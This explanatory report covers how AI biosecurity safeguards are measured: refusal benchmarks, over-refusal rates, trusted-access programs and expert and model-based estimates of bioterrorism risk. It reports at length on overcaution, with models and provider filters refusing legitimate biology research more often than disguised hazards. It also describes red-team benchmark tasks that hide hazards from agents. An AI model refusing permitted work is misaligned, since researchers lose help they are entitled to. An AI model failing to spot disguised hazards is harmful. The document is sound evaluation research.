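A safeguard can fail by letting a model answer a request it should refuse (under-refusal) or by blocking legitimate work (over-refusal). A single refusal rate cannot show how often each occurs. Suppose an evaluator sends 50 dangerous and 50 harmless requests to three models, and each model has a refusal rate of 50%. One might refuse exactly the dangerous requests, another might refuse at random, and the third might refuse only the harmless ones.

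Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found large differences of this kind between real models. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, but one concerns a harmless human protein, one a borderline case, and one a protein from a tightly regulated source. The researchers then calculated a standard measure called Youden's J:

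J = refusal rate on the riskiest prompts − refusal rate on the harmless prompts

A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of all the prompts. A third of the prompts were harmless, so it must have refused at least 84% of those, and its J was at most about 0.16.

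A high J is not always desirable, because even the riskiest prompts in the main set describe legitimate research. The measure also treats refusal as all or nothing, so it does not capture the partial help with caveats that half of the 18 leading models often gave on the riskiest prompts.

### How BioTIER works

SecureBio's benchmark BioTIER, published in July 2026, scores a model separately on requests it should refuse and requests it should permit. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

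| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No ordinary user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the "refuse" score and the third makes up the "permit" score. SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. Three small LLMs then voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. If it did, the reply counted as an answer, even with warnings, while a vague or general reply counted as a refusal.

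*BioTIER* did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gives a confident but useless reply to a dangerous question scores as badly as one that gives a useful reply. This could be unfair to a model whose developer removed hazardous material from its training data but did not train it to refuse. *BioTIER* describes the refuse score as a limit on how much information a user might get, not as a measure of uplift. The benchmark also uses single questions, with no deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, so a high score shows how a model responds to a direct request, not how well it would resist a determined attacker.

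### The trade-off between the two errors

The least cautious model refused 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. The models differed much less on the 144 permitted prompts. Most answered over 98% of them, and the exceptions were mainly the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of them, the lowest share of any model, and wrongly refused about 34.

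SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering permitted ones "real but bounded". Claude Opus 4.8's results support this description, because it refused almost as many of the dangerous prompts as Sonnet 4.6 (94.9%) but answered at least 86% of the permitted ones. Much of Sonnet 4.6's extra over-refusal therefore seems to have added very little protection.

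SecureBio also points to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of four models it tested twice. The model's refuse score rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, apparently because Google had added a filter.

| Model | Refuse score, May 2026 | Refuse score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

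None of the four models' permit scores changed by more than about two points, so Google evidently made Gemini much stricter without making it refuse many more harmless questions. But Gemini's refuse score of 73.5% is still far below the level at which over-refusal became common, so raising it to 95% might make over-refusal worse. The changes also mean that a safeguard score can go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

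Most of the wrongly refused prompts lay near the boundary between safe and risky requests. SecureBio deliberately included many such prompts, and ten of the 24 themes in the permitted set cover harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as virology, biosafety and biological weapons. A student asking about ordinary cell biology would therefore get far fewer refusals than Sonnet 4.6's score suggests. A virologist or biosafety officer might get more, since much of their work lies near the boundary. Where the boundary should lie is a matter of expert judgment, so some of these refusals may reflect disagreement about it.

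Overall scores can also hide a gap in one subject. One theme, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered but should have refused.

No model with downloadable weights refused even half of the prompts it should have, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that these models are about four months behind the leading restricted ones. SecureBio cites this figure and concludes that strict safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. That conclusion is right for help that both kinds of model can give. Safeguards still matter for help that only the leading restricted models can give, though perhaps only for a few months.

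### BioSecBench-Refusal and concealed hazards

BioTIER tests direct questions, but someone using an AI agent may give it files to analyze and a long task to complete. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairings of a model and a harness on such tasks. The benchmark, from LatchBio and American Wetware, has 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks. The Red-Team tasks are fictional scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, which an agent can recognize only by analyzing the material it receives.

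Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate work more often than the hazards. Claude Opus models refused both kinds of task most often, so they would look the most cautious if judged by refusal rates alone. But even a configuration with the highest rate on both would have a J of 0.62 − 0.74, or −0.12, which is worse than the J of 0 expected from a system that refused 70% of requests at random.

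Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model starts reasoning about it. The filter for GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words in the request rather than the underlying biology. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across configurations. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because systems that discriminated well but differed in strictness could produce the same figure. The higher refusal rates on legitimate work are much better evidence that the filters discriminate poorly.

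The researchers also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards this way, compared with 13% when asked to do the tasks. But in one GPT-5.5 configuration, the model itself now refused 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger may therefore also make it refuse more routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues call the benefit preliminary, because the filters left few decisions to the model.

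*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports a more encouraging later result. Grok 4.6 was the only model LatchBio had tested that both refused more than half of the concealed hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. This is a low standard, since a model that refused at random half of the time would score 50% on both. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning.

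### What fictional scenarios can show

The design of the benchmark probably makes filters look worse than they would in ordinary use. Its writers avoided obvious warning words in the concealed hazards, while many of the routine tasks contain them, so a filter that relies on such words will tend to miss the hazards and flag the routine tasks. The strictest Claude models refused about 95% of BioTIER's more direct prompts, far more than any configuration refused in this benchmark. The results therefore apply more to users who disguise their purpose than to those who ask openly. Nobody knows how common each kind of user is among people who intend harm, or how closely the scenarios resemble what they would write.

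An agent may help with a hazardous task even though it notices the danger, or because it does not understand the biology well enough to see it. Wintermute and colleagues accept that the score partly measures technical skill. They add that serious misuse would probably take many exchanges with a model, as well as laboratory results, so completing one fictional task does not necessarily give someone a dangerous capability.

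The routine tasks come from real research, but some carry risk, so Wintermute and colleagues do not expect an ideal agent to accept every one. They treat refusals as a measure of strictness, since each task matches work already published in a journal. A public chatbot might reasonably refuse some tasks that a system for verified scientists should accept.

### The cost to researchers

Legitimate requests far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small rate of over-refusal affects many people. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 biology requests are dangerous, and that a model refuses 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would refuse about 10 dangerous requests and 200 legitimate ones, so roughly 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. This could still be worthwhile if the refusals prevented catastrophic harm.

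Refusals are more disruptive when an agent is doing the work, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, the agent would finish only about 60% of the time. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the gap between refusals of routine work and refusals of concealed hazards widened as tasks moved from low to fairly high biosafety levels, so scientists who study more dangerous organisms may be affected most. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading AI models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration".

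Anthropic knowingly accepted this drawback when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic argues that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked requests fell by 85% after its August update, which could mean that the filter became more accurate or that it became more lenient. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't give a rate. GovAI recommends that developers report performance on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless prompts they block.

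### Trusted access

Developers' main answer to over-refusal is to give verified scientists less restricted versions of their models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Since September, eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply for access to its specialist biology model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In August, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a program it is developing with the US government, while other biologists and chemists remained limited to its Opus-class models. It now also offers professionals more permissive safeguards on several models through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

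These programs can help a university or a drug company, but they are less useful to people without an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable organization and a research purpose that fits its mission. The organization must also have controls against misuse by insiders, name someone to monitor access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Independent researchers and small laboratories may be unable to meet these conditions even if their work is harmless.

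Verification also establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. People can also share login details, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise their staff. GovAI therefore recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions.

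With trusted access, one model can also have several levels of residual risk, so GovAI wants developers to assess the safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. BioTIER's prompt sets allow for this distinction, because a version for verified biologists should answer the 149 dual-use prompts and still refuse the 249 in the most dangerous set. SecureBio's July scores cover only publicly available versions, which should refuse both sets.

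## Expert forecasts and models of the chance of harm

None of the tests described so far gives a probability of harm. Active Site could count the novices who managed to grow cells, and a larger trial would have made the result more precise. But the probability of harm also depends on how many people will try to start an epidemic next year with an AI model's help, and how many of them will fail, give up or get caught. Someone has to estimate these numbers, because nobody can count them in advance or work them out from a test score.

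Measured success rates and estimated risks can look alike because both are usually reported as a figure with a range. Having more people take part narrows the range around a measured rate, because that range reflects chance. The range around an estimated risk describes what someone believes, so more testing narrows it only if the tests address what that person was unsure about.

Researchers can estimate the chance of harm by asking experts for the probability directly, or by splitting the path to harm into factors, estimating each one and multiplying the estimates. The second method still depends on judgment, but a reader who disagrees with the result can see which factor to dispute.

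### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the largest study, as of 2025, of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

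Every forecaster estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what LLMs could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on VCT in early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
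| The same, with safeguards on LLMs and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67. The experts gave a slightly higher risk for a good score on a written test than for half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, even though the second is much closer to the harm. They may have taken an early VCT result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, or the difference may be noise in a small panel. The forecasts are better evidence that the experts expected the risk to rise several-fold than evidence for any exact figure.

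The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This figure is an opinion rather than a test result, and it covers several measures combined. The panel assumed that leading models would resist attempts to bypass their refusals, that developers would keep the models' weights private, and that major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Many models' weights are not private, and the downloadable models that SecureBio tested had weak safeguards.

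Most of the panel thought AI would not match the best virologists on VCT until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio compared models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The panel's forecast is not necessarily 1.5% now, because someone who expects an achievement in the 2030s and learns that it has already happened may decide either that AI is more dangerous than they thought or that the test was easier than they thought. A later survey by the same institute points toward the second reaction, although its respondents were a different group.

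### Predicting the laboratory trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the later survey in the post *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before Active Site had results from its trial, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many of the 153 novice participants would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs |
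|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists erred mainly by overestimating novices in general. They expected LLMs to add about ten percentage points and the superforecasters expected eight, but the virologists expected a smaller benefit as a ratio.

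The same people forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's forecast with no assumption about AI, even though o3 had passed the VCT milestone months earlier. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to the forecasters having seen one another's predictions, but only the trial's results are a reason to think the new forecasts are more accurate.

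The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median forecast of an outbreak in that case was 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk, presumably because someone who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

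Luca Righetti tried to make those other obstacles explicit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, considers one kind of attack, in which a person or a group of up to five, acting without a state or terrorist organization, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

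"Operational success" covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money to try.

The AI scenario assumes that models have passed two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomized trial, access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a particular virus by ten percentage points. The second is that graduates with AI average 7 out of 9 in a planning study like RAND's from 2024. In the table, figures separated by slashes are for PhDs, science graduates and others.

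| Factor | Without the AI scenario | With it | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Low |
| Operational success | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same | Medium |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Low |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
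| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The report's tables describe the operational figures as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". This appears to be a mistake, because the model multiplies by a success rate and the text gives the third group's success rate as 10% to 70%. The results tables also give 26% where the summary gives 33%.

Because every factor is uncertain, Righetti gave each one a range. A computer then drew a value from each range and multiplied the values together, repeating this 100,000 times. The median result is the headline estimate, and the range containing 90% of the results shows the uncertainty. The rounded figures in the table therefore do not multiply exactly to the published totals.

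| Result | Without the AI scenario | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try. If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, the estimate would rise to about 52,000 deaths a year. These figures leave out larger groups and states, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities.

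The figure of 14,000 deaths depends not only on the two thresholds but also on Righetti's assumption that twice as many science graduates and others would try if they knew that AI made success more likely. The increase in attempts matters because the factors multiply. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to try to one in a million keeps them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. The planning threshold does not affect the result, because Righetti assumes that the benefit of better plans roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people newly able to do the laboratory work.

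Published trials have not shown that any model meets the laboratory threshold. Active Site's trial found no benefit on the core tasks, but the upper end of its confidence interval corresponded to a success rate of about 17%, slightly above the 16.6% that a gain of ten percentage points would have produced. The trial therefore did not quite rule out a gain of that size, even for the models of mid-2025. Its harmless tasks were also only a proxy for the task in Righetti's threshold.

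### How far the estimates agree

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. At the median, they estimated that AI would raise the annual chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti reads this as broad agreement. But the six experts alone gave a median increase in expected deaths of only 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, compared with Righetti's increase of 12,000. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

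The reviewers also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably moved their figures closer to the report's. Righetti acknowledges this drawback and points to the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, whose members had not seen the draft. But Righetti used that panel's answers as part of the evidence for setting the factors, and the institute chose the five superforecasters from people who had done well in its study. So although the panel and the model agree, their estimates are not independent.

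The two estimates also describe different events, so it means little that 0.3% and 0.15% are close. The institute asked about any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while Righetti includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths but only if they come from a deliberate attack by a few people.

### The skeptical case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) doubted that the evidence could support much concern. They reviewed research on two ways AI might add to the risk: LLMs could give people information and help them plan, and biological tools could help them design harmful agents. They found the studies immature, often speculative and sometimes poorly documented. Only three of the four LLM studies they tabulated compared AI with the internet. None of those three showed a statistically significant benefit, and the same contractor worked on all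 three.

Peppin and colleagues objected to the threat models because getting information is only an early step, and no study had connected better information to success at the later steps. They concluded that the LLMs and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, but added that dismissing the possibility of future risk "would be irresponsible".

The skeptics were right about the gap between having information and acting on it, but they gave too much weight to the lack of statistically significant results in the RAND and OpenAI studies, which were small enough to miss a substantial benefit. The finding on written work is also out of date, since novices and biologists have both done much better with recent models than with the internet alone. The results of the laboratory trial are more consistent with the skeptics' view.

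Peppin and colleagues called for future experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, guided by more precise threat models. Active Site's randomized trial largely met the request for controls, but its conditions were only partly realistic because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and harmless materials. The trial also provided some of the missing evidence on how access to information relates to success in the laboratory.

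They also wanted analysis of the whole chain from intention to harm. No trial has covered it, and none could do so safely. Righetti's model covers the chain for one kind of attacker, but most of its inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Finally, they wanted more attention to AI models built for biology. The main trials gave people general-purpose LLMs, so progress on this has come from ratings such as the Global Risk Index and from RAND's tests of agents that operate biological tools.

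### Whether anyone can check the estimates

Forecasters improve by learning how wrong they were, but forecasts of rare events seldom give them that chance. The chance of no large human-caused epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Even at a constant risk of 1.5% a year, there is about a 50% chance of going 46 years without such an epidemic, so a decade without one would not show which forecast was better.

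Researchers have twice scored forecasts of intermediate events instead. The first panel underestimated how fast models would improve on a test, expecting progress on VCT at least five years later than it came. The second overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory, expecting about five times as many people with LLMs to finish the tasks as did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, there is no obvious correction to apply to forecasts of an epidemic. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the laboratory trial had put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, which is not very different from the 0.3% for all forecasters.

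More forecasts of this kind can be checked if Active Site repeats the trial. After seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with LLMs to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance of various disasters, including human-caused epidemics. In July, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Models can revise hundreds of forecasts as news arrives, but a good record on questions with known answers does not show that they can accurately estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. In September, the four models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while a panel of human experts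 had estimated 2%.

Weak inputs also limit the calculation's reliability. Righetti rates the evidence as low for three of the six factors. One input to laboratory success is how long attackers would keep trying. Righetti estimated this from past terrorist plots and the expert survey, then checked the answer against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. The estimate of deaths in an epidemic has a hundredfold range, even though its evidence is rated "high". Multiplying the factors compounds the uncertainty. The reviewers' ranges spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

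Qualified experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to cyberattacks. Its researchers found so few suitable experts that they consulted human experts about AI's effect for only one of their risk models and used LLMs to simulate experts for the others.

Righetti replies that developers and governments have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model, or blocks biologists from using it, has already acted on some view of the risk, even if it never wrote down a number. Anthropic called the remaining risk from Mythos 5.1 low "but still not negligible", which one reader could take to mean 0.01% a year and another 1%. With an explicit model, they could at least find out that they disagree, and about which factor.

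This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for trusting them. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either of the risks it compares. If Righetti has overstated the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, both risks are too high by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio would still be wrong if AI did not make more people willing to attempt an attack, since that assumption applies only to the AI scenario.

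Deciding whether a safeguard is justified also requires an estimate of the absolute risk, and the wide range of Righetti's estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Even the low end of the range for the AI scenario, about 1,200 deaths a year, could justify a safeguard that imposes little burden and would prevent most of those deaths. Whether to adopt a measure that keeps many scientists from using the best models may depend on which end of the range is closer to the truth.

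The model also helps researchers decide what to measure next. Of the three factors with the weakest evidence, trials can improve the evidence only for laboratory success. Governments may have private data on how many people would attempt an attack, but nobody can safely test whether an attack would become an epidemic.
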